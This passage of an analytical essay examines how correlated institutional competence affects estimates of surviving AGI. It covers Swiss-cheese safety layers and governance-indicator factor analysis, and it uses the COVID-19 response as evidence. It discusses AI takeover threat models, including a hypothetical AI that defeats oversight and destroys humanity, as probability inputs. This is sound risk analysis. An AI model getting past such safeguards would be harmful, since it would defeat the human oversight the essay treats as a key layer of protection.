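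Whether a longer list should lower the estimate depends on why it is longer. If someone splits each of the five conditions into ten smaller steps, the world has not become more dangerous. The competent world's overall chance of success should stay at 77%, so each of the fifty steps must have a chance of about 99.5%. Assigning 95% to each step would be the multiple-stage fallacy. But if someone discovers forty-five further problems that could each be lethal, a competent world has more chances to fail, and the estimate should fall.

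Soares could reply that by competence he means the ability to handle everything AGI turns out to require, including problems nobody has thought of yet. His claim would then be true by definition, but the probability of competence in this sense would no longer be fixed at 40%. Each newly discovered problem makes that standard harder to meet, so the longer list lowers the estimate after all.

He mentions another limit that does not have this weakness. Humanity might avoid the alignment problem altogether, for instance by learning to run accurate copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI. This route has its own dangers, and he is pessimistic about the alternatives he knows of. But if it has, say, a 2% chance of working, the overall chance of survival cannot fall below 2%, however many requirements he adds to the main route.

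### When one success is enough

The effect of a common factor reverses if the five items are safeguards and any one of them would prevent disaster. With independent chances of 50%, all five fail only 3.1% of the time, so the chance of safety is 97%. In the two-world example it drops to 80%, because the incompetent world has a 33% chance of losing every safeguard:

1 − (0.4 × 0.05⁵ + 0.6 × 0.8⁵) ≈ 0.80

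The risk of disaster rises from about 3% to about 20%, although no single safeguard has become less reliable.

Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure. A hospital might have two backup generators, each of which fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are unrelated, both generators will fail together one time in 10,000. But if they share a fuel tank, and a tenth of each generator's failures come from contaminated fuel that stops both, the hospital will lose both about one time in 1,000. A third generator would help a great deal if it ran on a different fuel, but hardly at all if it used the same tank. Engineers therefore try to vary the design, location and supply of backups, as well as adding more.

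Cappelen and colleagues apply a related idea, the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, to AI. Each layer of protection is a slice with holes, and disaster gets through only where the holes line up. Their four layers are, in order, technical barriers, a ban, alignment and oversight. They calculate the chance that AI destroys humanity by multiplying together each layer's chance of failing, given that all the earlier layers have failed. If each of these chances is 50%, the result is 6.25%. If each is 90%, the result is about 66%, and if each is 10%, it is one in 10,000.

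They consider the most optimistic of these figures unwarranted and argue that the risk is at least about 5%. To put the risk as low as 5%, someone who is 80% sure that technical barriers or a ban will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful must also be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if AI did become that powerful.

The method is correct however closely the layers are related, because every probability after the first is conditional, but choosing the right numbers is difficult. A reader who thinks that each layer has about an even chance of working may enter 50% four times and get a 6.25% risk of disaster. That would be right for each layer considered alone. But if all four depend on competence as in the two-world example, their chances of working, given that every earlier layer has failed, are 50%, 23%, 20% and 20%, and the risk of disaster is about 25%, four times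 the reader's estimate.

However, the four layers probably do not all share one cause. Whether science permits extremely powerful AI has little to do with the quality of governments or companies. If technical barriers keep an independent 50% chance and the other three layers follow the two-world example, the risk is about 15%. This is well above the 6.25% for four independent layers, but the one unrelated layer removes a large part of the danger, as the generator with its own fuel would.

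Cappelen and colleagues describe the obstacles facing the layers as structurally independent, though they later grant that some of those facing alignment and oversight overlap. Both layers have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years and rely on fallible people, and conflict between humans and AI systems would strain both. One layer can also weaken another directly. In a scenario they imagine, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Oversight's temporary success makes a ban less likely, and a common factor such as competence cannot represent that effect.

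The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used a similar structure to estimate the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He gave humanity a 10% chance of never building superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe, a 70% chance that better alignment methods work if ordinary training does not, a 60% chance that people catch and shut down dangerous systems if both fail, and a 20% chance that superintelligence could not defeat humanity anyway. He said that each figure assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms replied that stating this assumption does not guarantee that the numbers reflect it. Better alignment methods get the same 70% as ordinary training, even though the failure of ordinary training would suggest that alignment is hard, that developers are careless, or both. The second 70% is defensible only if Bentham's Bulldog would have put better methods well above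 70% before learning that ordinary training had failed. Harms also objected that the stages leave out other routes to disaster, including the gradual loss of human power to AI systems and deliberate misuse, which Bentham's Bulldog separately put at 8%.

### Conditions that partly replace one another

Few writers think that success requires meeting every condition or that meeting just one is enough. Alex Lintz developed a model between these extremes, loosely inspired by a conversation with Soares. Its three pillars are technical alignment research, careful decisions about whether to deploy a system, and coordination among those able to deploy one. Lintz suggests imagining that humanity needs 100 points in total, which it could earn by getting about 33 from each pillar, or 90 from one and 5 from each of the others. Some progress on every pillar is usually necessary. He presents the points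 as an aid to intuition and leaves open whether the pillars count equally and where the thresholds lie.

His scenarios show how substitution might work and how it might fail. In one, researchers find a complete and easily applied solution to alignment and send it to every laboratory. Competition is intense and leadership poor, but the companies can see that the solution works, so they use it and humanity survives. In another, the companies' good judgement does not make up for a collapse of coordination. The leading companies form a coalition with careful leaders and a large lead, but the American government breaks it up under antitrust law, and one former member deploys an unsafe system for fear that the others will do so first.

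Lintz expects progress on the pillars to be correlated, partly because a more competent world would do better on all of them. He also thinks progress on one pillar can directly advance another. If researchers could reliably read an AGI's mind, he would award 60 points for the technical achievement, and another 60 on deployment would follow with little extra effort, since anyone could then see whether a system was safe. A small group could produce this second kind of correlation through a technical discovery, even if the world were not competent, as long as others could use the result.

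The two-world example can show the effect of partial substitution if success requires at least a certain number of the five items. Each item's chance stays at 50% throughout.

| Items that must succeed | Chance if independent | Chance in the two-world example |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 of 5 | 97% | 80% |
| at least 2 of 5 | 81% | 56% |
| at least 3 of 5 | 50% | 43% |
| at least 4 of 5 | 19% | 39% |
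| all 5 | 3% | 31% |

The common factor lowers the chance of success when three or fewer items must succeed, and raises it when four or more must. It also makes the exact number required less important. Requiring four items instead of three lowers the chance of success by 31 percentage points if the items are independent, compared with 4 points in the two-world example. In that example, the chance of success under either requirement is close to 40%, the chance of a competent world, because a competent world nearly always meets the requirement and an incompetent one seldom does.

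Evidence that institutions are a common factor should therefore move people's estimates in opposite directions, depending on whether they see the items as requirements or alternatives. Someone who agrees with Soares that nearly everything must go right should become more hopeful, because independent requirements would almost never all be met. Someone who relies on several layers of protection, as Bentham's Bulldog does, should become less hopeful, because a common factor makes those layers more likely to fail together.

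## Whether institutional competence is one thing or many

The effect of a common factor on the odds depends on how well success at one task predicts success at another. Political scientists have data on this for governments, and psychologists have some for small groups in laboratories.

### The two hypotheses

The general-factor hypothesis holds that every country or organisation has one underlying level of competence, which affects everything it does. Its score in any domain is then

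score = loading × general competence + a part specific to that domain

where scores and general competence are scaled to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the specific parts are unrelated to general competence and to one another. The square of the loading is the share of the differences between countries in that domain that general competence accounts for. With a loading of 0.9 it accounts for 81% of them, and with a loading of 0.4 for only 16%.

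The separate-capacities hypothesis sets every loading on the common factor to zero. On this view, a country builds its courts, tax office and health service one by one, each with its own staff, budget and history, and the quality of one does not predict that of another. Yudkowsky's notion of adequacy fits either hypothesis, because it applies to one sector, one good and one price at a time.

Anything between these extremes is possible, so the useful question is how large the loadings are. The correlation between two domains is the product of their loadings. If scores follow a bell curve, a country that is above the median in one domain is also above the median in the other with probability

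1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. This gives 50% when r is zero, 67% when it is 0.5 and 86% when it is 0.9.

### Six indicators that behave like one

The best-known data are the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which rate over 200 countries on six aspects of government. To build the ratings, Kraay, Kaufmann and Mastruzzi (*The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, 2010) take several hundred variables from 31 sources, including surveys, non-governmental organisations, public bodies and firms that sell business information. They sort these variables into the six aspects and combine each group into a weighted average with a margin of error.

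Langbein and Knack (2010), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, tested whether the six ratings measure six different things. They used factor analysis, which finds the smallest number of unobserved variables that could produce the correlations among a set of measures. They concluded that all six appeared to measure "the same broad concept". They also tested a model in which five of the indicators cause the sixth, control of corruption, and a model that combines this one with the single-concept model. All three models fitted the data about equally well.

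A later analysis of the same indicators shows how strong the single factor is. In a Harvard bachelor's thesis, Drumm (2015), in *Distinguishing Earth, Water, Fire, and Air*, analysed 1,609 yearly observations from about half the countries, covering 1996 to 2013, and obtained these loadings:

| Indicator | Loading on one factor | Share of differences the factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of law | 0.97 | 95% |
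| Government effectiveness | 0.96 | 92% |
| Control of corruption | 0.96 | 91% |
| Regulatory quality | 0.93 | 86% |
| Voice and accountability | 0.81 | 65% |
| Political stability and absence of violence | 0.76 | 58% |

The factor accounts for 81% of the differences across all six indicators. Taken at face value, this strongly supports the general-factor hypothesis. *Cultural Diversity and Its Impact on Governance* (2021) notes that some researchers average the six into a single index.

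### Common cause or mutual causation

Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2010), the economists who produce the indicators, replied to Langbein and Knack in the same year. They compared the problem to the correlation between university education and earnings. University may teach skills that employers pay for, or clever people may both go to university and earn more. Either explanation would produce the same correlation, so the correlation cannot show which is right.

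The same holds for corruption and accountable government. With only those two indicators, the competing explanations are:

Common cause: low corruption ← good government → accountability

Mutual causation: low corruption ⇄ accountability

Some general quality of government could produce both low corruption and confidence in elections, or the two could affect each other directly: voters who can remove corrupt officials reduce corruption, and less corruption strengthens people's confidence in elections. Langbein and Knack tested for a causal link with a regression and for a common cause with factor analysis, but both methods start from the same correlation. If it is 0.76, for example, the regression will "explain" 58% of the differences in corruption, because 0.76 squared is 0.58, and factor analysis will find a strong shared factor. Kaufmann and colleagues were therefore unsurprised that both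 models fitted, and saw no reason to conclude, as Langbein and Knack had, that the indicators were a "tautology".

The reply is right about the statistics. It answers the charge that the indicators are meaningless, but it also means that their correlations cannot establish a common cause, since mutual causation could produce them too. The difference may not matter to a forecaster, because success in one domain is a reason to expect success in another either way. It matters a lot to a reformer. Under mutual causation, cleaning up one agency should gradually improve others, but under a common cause the benefits will not spread unless the reform reaches that cause.

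Wealth is another possible common cause. *Sufficient reductions in regression with mixed predictors* (2021), a statistics paper that uses the indicators as an example, reports that across the twelve South American countries, all six correlate strongly with one another and positively with income per person. Rich countries can afford better courts, regulators and police, so all six scores could rise together even if each institution were run separately. Good government may also make countries richer.

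### Whether raters create the factor

The indicators record perceptions, which raises the possibility of a halo effect, in which a general impression colours judgements about particulars. An expert who thinks of Denmark as a well-run country may rate its courts, its regulators and its police highly without knowing much about any of them:

Halo effect: rating for corruption ← the rater's general impression → rating for accountability

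If every rater did this, factor analysis would find one strong factor even if countries' actual capacities were unrelated. Langbein and Knack (2008) came close to this view in *The worldwide governance indicators and tautology*. They concluded that each index reflects perceptions of governance in general, and thought the same was true of Transparency International's corruption index.

Ratings of different institutional qualities can also correlate because their definitions overlap. Knoll and Zloczysti (2011), in *The Good Governance Indicators of the Millennium Challenge Account*, point out that the enforceability of contracts could belong under either rule of law or government effectiveness, and the quality of public auditors under either government effectiveness or control of corruption. Two ratings that draw on nearly the same facts will agree whether or not general competence exists.

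Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2007), in *Worldwide Governance Indicators Project*, had already rejected eleven criticisms of the indicators as conceptually mistaken or lacking evidence. Some raters also have reasons to be accurate, since a firm that sells risk assessments will lose clients if its judgements are poor. None of this shows how large the halo effect is. More factor analysis of the same ratings would not help, because a halo effect produces the same pattern as real general competence.

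Measures that do not rely on raters are more informative. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman distinguished three dimensions of state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions: extracting revenue, maintaining order by force, and administering policy. Their indicators included countable things, such as tax receipts and the frequency of censuses, alongside expert ratings. The three dimensions were so closely related that Hanson and Sigman combined them into one general measure. The general factor is therefore less likely to be purely a product of raters' impressions. Wealth could still explain much of it, however, and some correlation is to be expected because a state needs tax revenue to pay for police and administrators.

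### A weaker factor among similar countries

The single factor is strongest when an analysis includes every country. Knoll and Zloczysti studied seven indicators that an American aid programme used to choose recipients: five of the World Bank's six, plus ratings of political rights and civil liberties from the think tank Freedom House. Across all countries between 1996 and 2009, one factor accounted for 81% of the differences. Among low-income countries it accounted for 60%, and a second factor, citizens' participation in government, accounted for another 18%. In the model that fitted best, the quality of government and citizens' participation correlated at 0.56.

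The correlations between individual indicators also fell. The correlation between government effectiveness and control of corruption was 0.93 across all countries but 0.68 among poor ones, and the correlation between control of corruption and regulatory quality fell from 0.86 to 0.51. By the formula above, a country above the median in control of corruption would have an 83% chance of also being above the median in regulatory quality when compared with all countries, but only a 67% chance when compared with other poor countries.

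Drumm objected that the World Bank uses the two Freedom House ratings to construct its voice and accountability indicator, so these three measures were bound to move together and look like a separate factor. This is a good reason to distrust the participation factor, but it does not explain the lower correlations between corruption, effectiveness and regulation, which are outside that group.

Most of the fall may occur simply because poor countries differ less from one another in general competence than countries do worldwide. If they differed only 40% as much, while the parts specific to each domain varied as much as they do worldwide, a correlation of 0.93 would fall to about 0.69, very close to what Knoll and Zloczysti found. General competence would still matter as much for institutions in poor countries as in rich ones, but it would explain less of the variation among poor countries.

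This limits what we can learn about AI from the indicators. The few countries able to build the most advanced systems are also an unusual sample, and a factor that separates Denmark from Somalia may do little to predict which of two technologically advanced countries will regulate AI better. Knoll and Zloczysti did not analyse rich countries separately, so the size of the effect among them is unknown.

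Drumm thought that even the six World Bank indicators needed two factors, which he called competence and the vigour of the social contract. A model with one factor misestimated three of the fifteen correlations between indicators by more than 0.05, and adding a second factor brought all of them within that margin. But a small improvement in fit is weak evidence for a distinct capacity, and the single factor accounted for nearly everything the indicators had in common.

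Drumm's analysis of 46 indicators from four indexes, covering developing and transition countries, is better evidence of separate capacities. He found four factors, which he interpreted as effectiveness, responsiveness to citizens, freedom from internal tension, and popular support combined with freedom from external pressure. Brazil scored much higher on responsiveness than on the others, while Nigeria, where the armed group Boko Haram was active, scored exceptionally low on freedom from internal tension. But before he adjusted the factors to make them easier to interpret, the strongest one accounted for about 58% of the total variation. His results therefore suggest a large general factor and several narrower ones.

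Research ability may be one of these narrower capacities, which matters because alignment is a research problem. *Developing an Index of National Research Capacity* (2023) applied factor analysis to measures of countries' scientific output and political setting, such as academic freedom and open internet access. The research measures were mainly associated with one factor and the governance measures with another. This shows that strength in science and good governance are distinguishable, but it cannot show that they are independent, because the method used, varimax rotation, requires the factors to be uncorrelated.

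### General ability in small groups

Psychologists can avoid halo effects by giving many groups the same tasks and scoring the results. Anita Woolley and colleagues did this in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), which reported two studies with 699 people in total. In one, 40 groups of three solved puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28, and a single factor accounted for 43% of the differences between groups. Groups that scored well on this factor also did better at draughts against a computer, a task not used to calculate the factor.

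The factor correlated only weakly with the average or highest intelligence of a group's members. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading other people's emotions and took turns speaking more equally. Woolley and colleagues concluded that groups have a general ability of their own, much as individuals do.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed this in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017). In three studies with 312 people, individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences in group intelligence, and equal turn-taking made no difference. Also in 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They again found a general factor, and how well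 members worked together predicted a group's score on it better than their individual skills did.

The pooled data make it likely that the factor exists, although some of the same researchers produced both the original finding and the later analysis. Its cause is less certain. If Bates and Gupta are right, choosing able people would improve a group's work on almost everything, but if Riedl and colleagues are right, changing how people work together would do more. Either way, the practical effect is modest: with a correlation of 0.28, a group that beats the median on one task has about a 59% chance of beating it on another, compared with 50% by chance.

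### From many countries to one civilization

Even a very strong common factor across countries would not show that a single civilization's performance in different domains rises and falls together. Suppose that three countries score on average 20, 50 and 80 for both their courts and their hospitals. In each country the two services compete for the same money, so whenever the courts gain five points the hospitals lose five. Countries with better courts would then have better hospitals on average, even though the two scores move in opposite directions within each country.

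Soares's argument is about a single world that has to solve several problems in a limited time. As with the flood office, the relevant correlation is the one that remains once we know roughly how competent existing institutions are. Much of the factor in the governance indicators reflects well-known differences, such as those between Denmark and Somalia. Ranking governments on familiar tasks does little to reduce our uncertainty about how well any of them will cope with a new and much harder problem.

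A ranking also doesn't show how competent governments are in absolute terms. The indicators in these studies are scaled to a world average of zero, so the scores would not change if every government deteriorated equally. They can support a claim that some countries are better governed than others, but not Soares's claim that humanity as a whole falls well short of what AI will require.

The six indicators also leave out the institutions that work on alignment, namely companies and the international research community, and the trust between rivals that restraint requires.

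The Soviet Union shows that a state can be outstanding at one branch of applied science and disastrous at another under the same leadership and with the same economy. It launched the first satellite in October 1957 and sent the first person into space in April 1961. In the same years it protected Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and whose doctrines had been official policy since 1948. He returned to the presidency of the country's agricultural academy in 1961, months after the first space flight, and kept his influence until Nikita Khrushchev lost power in 1964.

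Incentives are a plausible explanation. A rocket that explodes on the launch pad is hard to pass off as a success, but officials could blame a poor harvest on the weather or on farmers who had not followed instructions. Lysenko's critics also risked their careers, and some had earlier lost their lives. This suggests that performance depended not only on how capable people were but also on whether they could see failures and report them safely.

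A single case chosen for its contrast cannot show how common such unevenness is. It also does not refute the general-factor hypothesis, which allows for differences between domains. Even with loadings of 0.9, nearly a fifth of the variation in each domain is independent of general competence. But the case rules out the strict version of the hypothesis, in which a state's general competence determines how well it does at every task.

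### What data would settle the matter

A better test would follow the same countries over several decades and record countable results from tasks that are as different as possible. The aid programme that Knoll and Zloczysti examined already uses some measures of this kind, including vaccination rates, the share of girls who finish primary school and the number of days needed to start a business. Researchers could also count pandemic deaths, adjusted for the age of the population. They would have to adjust for income and for how hard each task was at the time.

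The hypotheses predict different patterns of change. If competence is a common cause, vaccination, schooling and business registration should all improve within a few years of an improvement in something they share, such as how the state recruits its officials. If the domains affect one another, a reform confined to one agency should be followed by gains in others. If capacities are separate, only the reformed agency should improve. Reforms that reach some regions earlier than others for arbitrary reasons would provide the clearest evidence, because the regions not yet reformed show what would have happened without the reform.

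Long series of ratings already exist. *Kernel-based independence tests for causal structure learning on functional data* (2023), a paper on inferring causes from data recorded over time, uses the six governance indicators for 182 countries from 1996 to 2020. Changes in ratings address this question better than a single year's ranking, but a halo effect could distort them too, since one scandal may lower all of a country's ratings at once.

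For AI, the most useful tasks to study would resemble the success conditions: funding research into a danger that has not yet materialised, regulating a new industry, and holding back while a rival goes ahead. Countries have faced these tasks less often than they have run schools, and the cases are not independent because governments copy one another and respond to the same events.

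## What the COVID-19 response shows

Soares treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a trial run for how the world would handle dangerous AI. He touched on it in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* and explained his reasoning later in 2022, in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. The argument has three premises:

1. The pandemic was a clear warning.
2. Institutions failed to respond to it properly.
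3. AI is a harder problem.

He concludes that governments will probably fail with AI too. He also doubts that a warning shot (a limited, survivable AI incident that reveals a larger danger) would change this.

In early 2021 Soares urged effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, to push governments towards sensible policies on biological risk as practice for AI. His main test was whether the world would ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more transmissible or more deadly to study them. He expected a ban to be far easier to achieve than restraining AI, because only a few researchers wanted to do the work and governments often paid for it. By late 2022 he judged that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing".

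The argument covers both how governments handled the emergency and what they did afterwards to prevent another one. A government could do well at one and badly at the other.

### Three American failures

As evidence about the emergency itself, Soares wrote that the American federal government banned private COVID testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment.

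The claim about testing is close to the truth. American hospital and commercial laboratories can normally use tests they have designed themselves without federal approval. When the health secretary declared an emergency in early February 2020, these laboratories needed authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For most of that month the only authorised test came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and many state laboratories could not get its kits to work. The health department's inspector general later blamed weak internal controls at the CDC. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories start testing before it had reviewed their methods. For over three weeks, federal rules had therefore had much the same effect as a ban on private testing, though the government never banned it outright. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor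 of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) likewise lists early rules that delayed diagnostic equipment among the reasons for the disjointed American response.

The confiscations are harder to establish. Charlie Baker, the governor of Massachusetts, said that federal authorities at the port of New York had seized three million masks his state had ordered. The Federal Emergency Management Agency denied taking equipment from states. Andrew Artenstein, a hospital executive in the same state, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2020 that FBI agents questioned him as he collected a shipment of masks, and that only a call to a member of Congress stopped the Department of Homeland Security from diverting it. These accounts show that federal agencies interfered with at least some local purchases, but not that they had a general policy of confiscation.

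Soares is right about the advice on masks. On 29 February 2020 the surgeon general told Americans to stop buying masks, saying that they did not protect the general public but that health workers needed them. The CDC reversed this advice on 3 April and recommended cloth face coverings. Officials had a good reason to save scarce masks for hospitals, but they defended the policy by claiming that masks did not protect the public, and they soon had to withdraw that claim. A large randomised trial in Bangladesh later found that promoting masks reduced symptomatic infections by about 9%.

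All three examples date from the first months of the pandemic and concern one national government. They are good evidence that a rich country with excellent scientists can respond badly to a fast-moving danger. Since Soares picked them for being failures, they are weaker evidence about institutions in general.

### Britain's late lockdown

Britain held a public inquiry into the successes and failures of its COVID-19 response. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* covers political decisions by the governments of the United Kingdom, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and describes their response as repeatedly "too little, too late". The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025) reports 230,000 deaths linked to COVID-19 across the country.

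The virus was visibly spreading around the world in early 2020, but officials had too few tests to see how far it had spread in Britain. The health department wrongly assured ministers that the country was ready. By 13 March it was clear that Britain had several times as many cases as officials had thought. The government advised people to isolate and keep their distance on 16 March, and imposed a mandatory lockdown from 23 March. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, which would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. It also thought that earlier advisory measures might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary.

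The estimate comes from a model that Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2021. In the model, acting a week earlier cuts deaths in the first wave from 48,600 to 25,600. The 95% interval around the lower figure runs from 15,900 to 38,400, so even if the model's assumptions are correct, acting earlier might have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths.

The Inquiry left this uncertainty out of its executive summary and stated that modelling had "established" the result. Ed Humpherson (2026), the head of Britain's statistics regulator, told the Inquiry in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that this wording could mislead the public. He had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College professor who gave the figure in evidence, that the model assumed both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March had begun a week earlier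 than they did. The figure of 23,000 deaths therefore includes the effect of earlier voluntary measures as well as an earlier lockdown. Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definite, but said that the conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence and still stood.

Other statisticians doubt that the lockdown started the epidemic's decline. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) point out that deaths, intensive-care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April, earlier than policymakers expected. Deaths typically came three weeks or more after infection, so fatal infections may have started to fall before the 23 March lockdown, while people were already changing their behaviour voluntarily. Knock and colleagues instead found that only the lockdown reliably stopped the epidemic from growing. The disagreement matters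 more for deciding whether governments should use compulsion than for judging whether Britain acted too slowly, because voluntary measures would also have prevented more infections if they had started earlier.

A more basic objection is that deaths from COVID-19 are an incomplete measure of success. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), a paper by Simon Wood and colleagues, argues that restrictions cost far more per year of life saved than the £30,000 that Britain's health service normally accepts for a new medicine. Large economic shocks have also shortened lives in the past, so the restrictions may not have saved lives overall. If this is right, a government that imposed fewer restrictions was not necessarily less competent. But the costs are a reason to act early, if the Inquiry is right that prompt, milder measures could have shortened or avoided the lockdown.

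The delays in autumn 2020 are harder to excuse because governments knew much more about the virus by then. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but waited until 23 October to impose a two-week closure. Northern Ireland's divided government chose a four-week closure after advisers had asked for six weeks. England's restrictions were too weak to stop the spread. Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. These governments faced the same virus with similar health services and scientific advice, which suggests that political decisions explain much of the difference between them. The Inquiry found that all four had learned from their earlier mistakes by the time the Delta variant arrived in spring 2021, and delayed reopening until more people had been vaccinated.

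### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccine development was one of the most successful public projects of recent decades. Chinese researchers published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and by December British and American regulators had authorised a vaccine that had proved highly effective in large trials. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, set by the mumps vaccine in the 1960s. Britain was the first country to approve a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine and start a vaccination programme.

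The American government contributed through Operation Warp Speed, a programme announced in May 2020 that eventually committed around $18 billion. Companies normally test a vaccine in stages and build factories only once they are confident that it works, because most candidates fail. Warp Speed backed several candidates, paid for manufacturing while the trials were still running, and ordered hundreds of millions of doses in advance. Taxpayers would lose the money spent on any vaccine that failed, but doses of a successful one would be ready months sooner. Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, took no development money but had a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses.

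Estimates of how many deaths the vaccines prevented vary widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, modeled transmission in 185 countries and territories and estimated 19.8 million in the first year of vaccination, or 14.4 million based on officially reported deaths. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Health Forum*, estimated only about 2.5 million from 2020 to 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million. The estimates differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how many people would have caught the virus and died without vaccines, which nobody can observe. Even the lowest of these figures is many times the number of lives an earlier British lockdown might have saved.

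Distribution went less well. American officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020 but reached about three million. Poor countries waited much longer for doses than rich ones. Watson and colleagues calculated that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each had met the target of the international programme COVAX, which was to vaccinate a fifth of its population by the end of 2021.

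Britain also did excellent medical research while its pandemic policy was failing. The RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments on patients across the country's hospitals, began in March 2020, the same month as the late lockdown. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The United States badly mishandled the start of testing but ran an outstanding vaccine programme in the same year under the same president. These contrasts are hard to explain if a country has a single level of competence that determines everything it does.

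Incentives and feedback explain more of the difference. Vaccine companies stood to earn billions if they succeeded, regulators already knew how to check whether a vaccine worked, and a failed trial would have been obvious. A minister who imposed an early lockdown would have taken the blame for closed schools and lost jobs, and could never have identified the people it saved. Warp Speed also built on years of research into messenger RNA vaccines and related coronaviruses, so its success does not show that governments could produce the necessary science from nothing in a year.

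### Preparedness scores and deaths

Countries fared very differently in the pandemic, so researchers can ask which national characteristics went with lower death rates. In October 2019, shortly before the outbreak, the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners published the Global Health Security Index. It uses 140 questions to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain second.

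*Explaining covid-19 performance* (Baum, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) found that by October 2020 countries with higher scores on the index had reported more COVID-19 deaths per person, with a correlation of 0.35. It suggested ten reasons for this. Island nations such as New Zealand could close their borders, for example, and the index measured what a country could do but not whether its political leaders would do it. The United States earned high marks for training epidemiologists, but political interference kept the CDC from applying their science. The average score was only 40, however, which correctly indicated that the world as a whole was poorly prepared.

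*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries more carefully, using data up to September 2021. It estimated each country's infections and the share of infected people who died, then adjusted for factors that governments could not readily control, such as age, altitude and seasonal effects. Age alone accounted for 47% of the differences in the share who died. After these adjustments, neither preparedness scores nor measures of health-care capacity predicted infections or the chance of dying once infected.

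Bollyky and colleagues found that trust and low corruption predicted fewer infections. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least the level in Denmark would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13%, and raising people's trust in one another to the Danish level would have reduced them by about 40%. A plausible reason is that people follow inconvenient rules more willingly when they trust the source of the advice and expect others to comply. Vaccination rates were also higher where trust was high. But the researchers could not rule out that something else, such as low inequality, produces both trust and good health outcomes. Trust also did not predict what share of infected people died.

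Their results also show that preventing infection and keeping patients alive are partly separate abilities, even within one country's response to one disease. Iceland and Singapore had few infections and few deaths per infection, while India, Bolivia and Peru did badly on both. But Taiwan and Vietnam had few infections and many deaths per infection, and Georgia and Qatar had the reverse.

Ledesma and colleagues compared 183 countries and found more support for the index. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, because many poor countries miss most of their COVID-19 deaths. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number expected if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. The correlation between preparedness and excess deaths was +0.11 before this adjustment for age, small enough that it could be chance, and −0.39 after it, so better-prepared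 countries tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure. Rich countries count their dead more thoroughly and have older populations, and both facts had made prepared countries look worse than they were.

Government effectiveness, one of the index's many components, had a correlation of −0.60 with the death rate. By the formula used earlier for governance scores, a country with above-average government effectiveness would have about a 70% chance of a below-average death rate, compared with 63% for a country with an above-average preparedness score. General quality of government thus predicted death rates better than specific preparations for an epidemic did, as one would expect if competence is partly a common factor.

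This finding is much less certain than it appears because it depends on which estimates of deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they repeated the analysis with estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*, the relationship between preparedness and deaths disappeared. In countries with low scores, the institute's estimates are generally two to three times as high as the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues argue that the other two sources rely too heavily on official death counts, which miss as many as nine deaths in ten in parts of Africa. They may be right, but in most of Africa and much of Asia all three sets of figures come from statistical models rather than records. If a model is built on the assumption that countries with weak institutions have more unrecorded deaths,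 it will produce a correlation between weak institutions and deaths whether or not one exists. One part of the index, the "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness, inequality and infrastructure, still predicted lower death rates with all three sources.

The researchers were also not independent of the index. Three of the eight worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and two at Brown University, which the paper's acknowledgements list among the institutions that helped construct the index. The researchers declared no competing interests. They published the result that went against them, but an independent team would be better placed to decide which death estimates to trust most.

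Bollyky and colleagues found no significant relationship between government effectiveness and either infections or deaths per infection, even though their data came from the same institute. They adjusted for more national characteristics and studied different outcomes, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. Together, the results suggest only that broad social and political conditions probably mattered more than formal preparations, and nobody has shown how much of this effect was due to competence.

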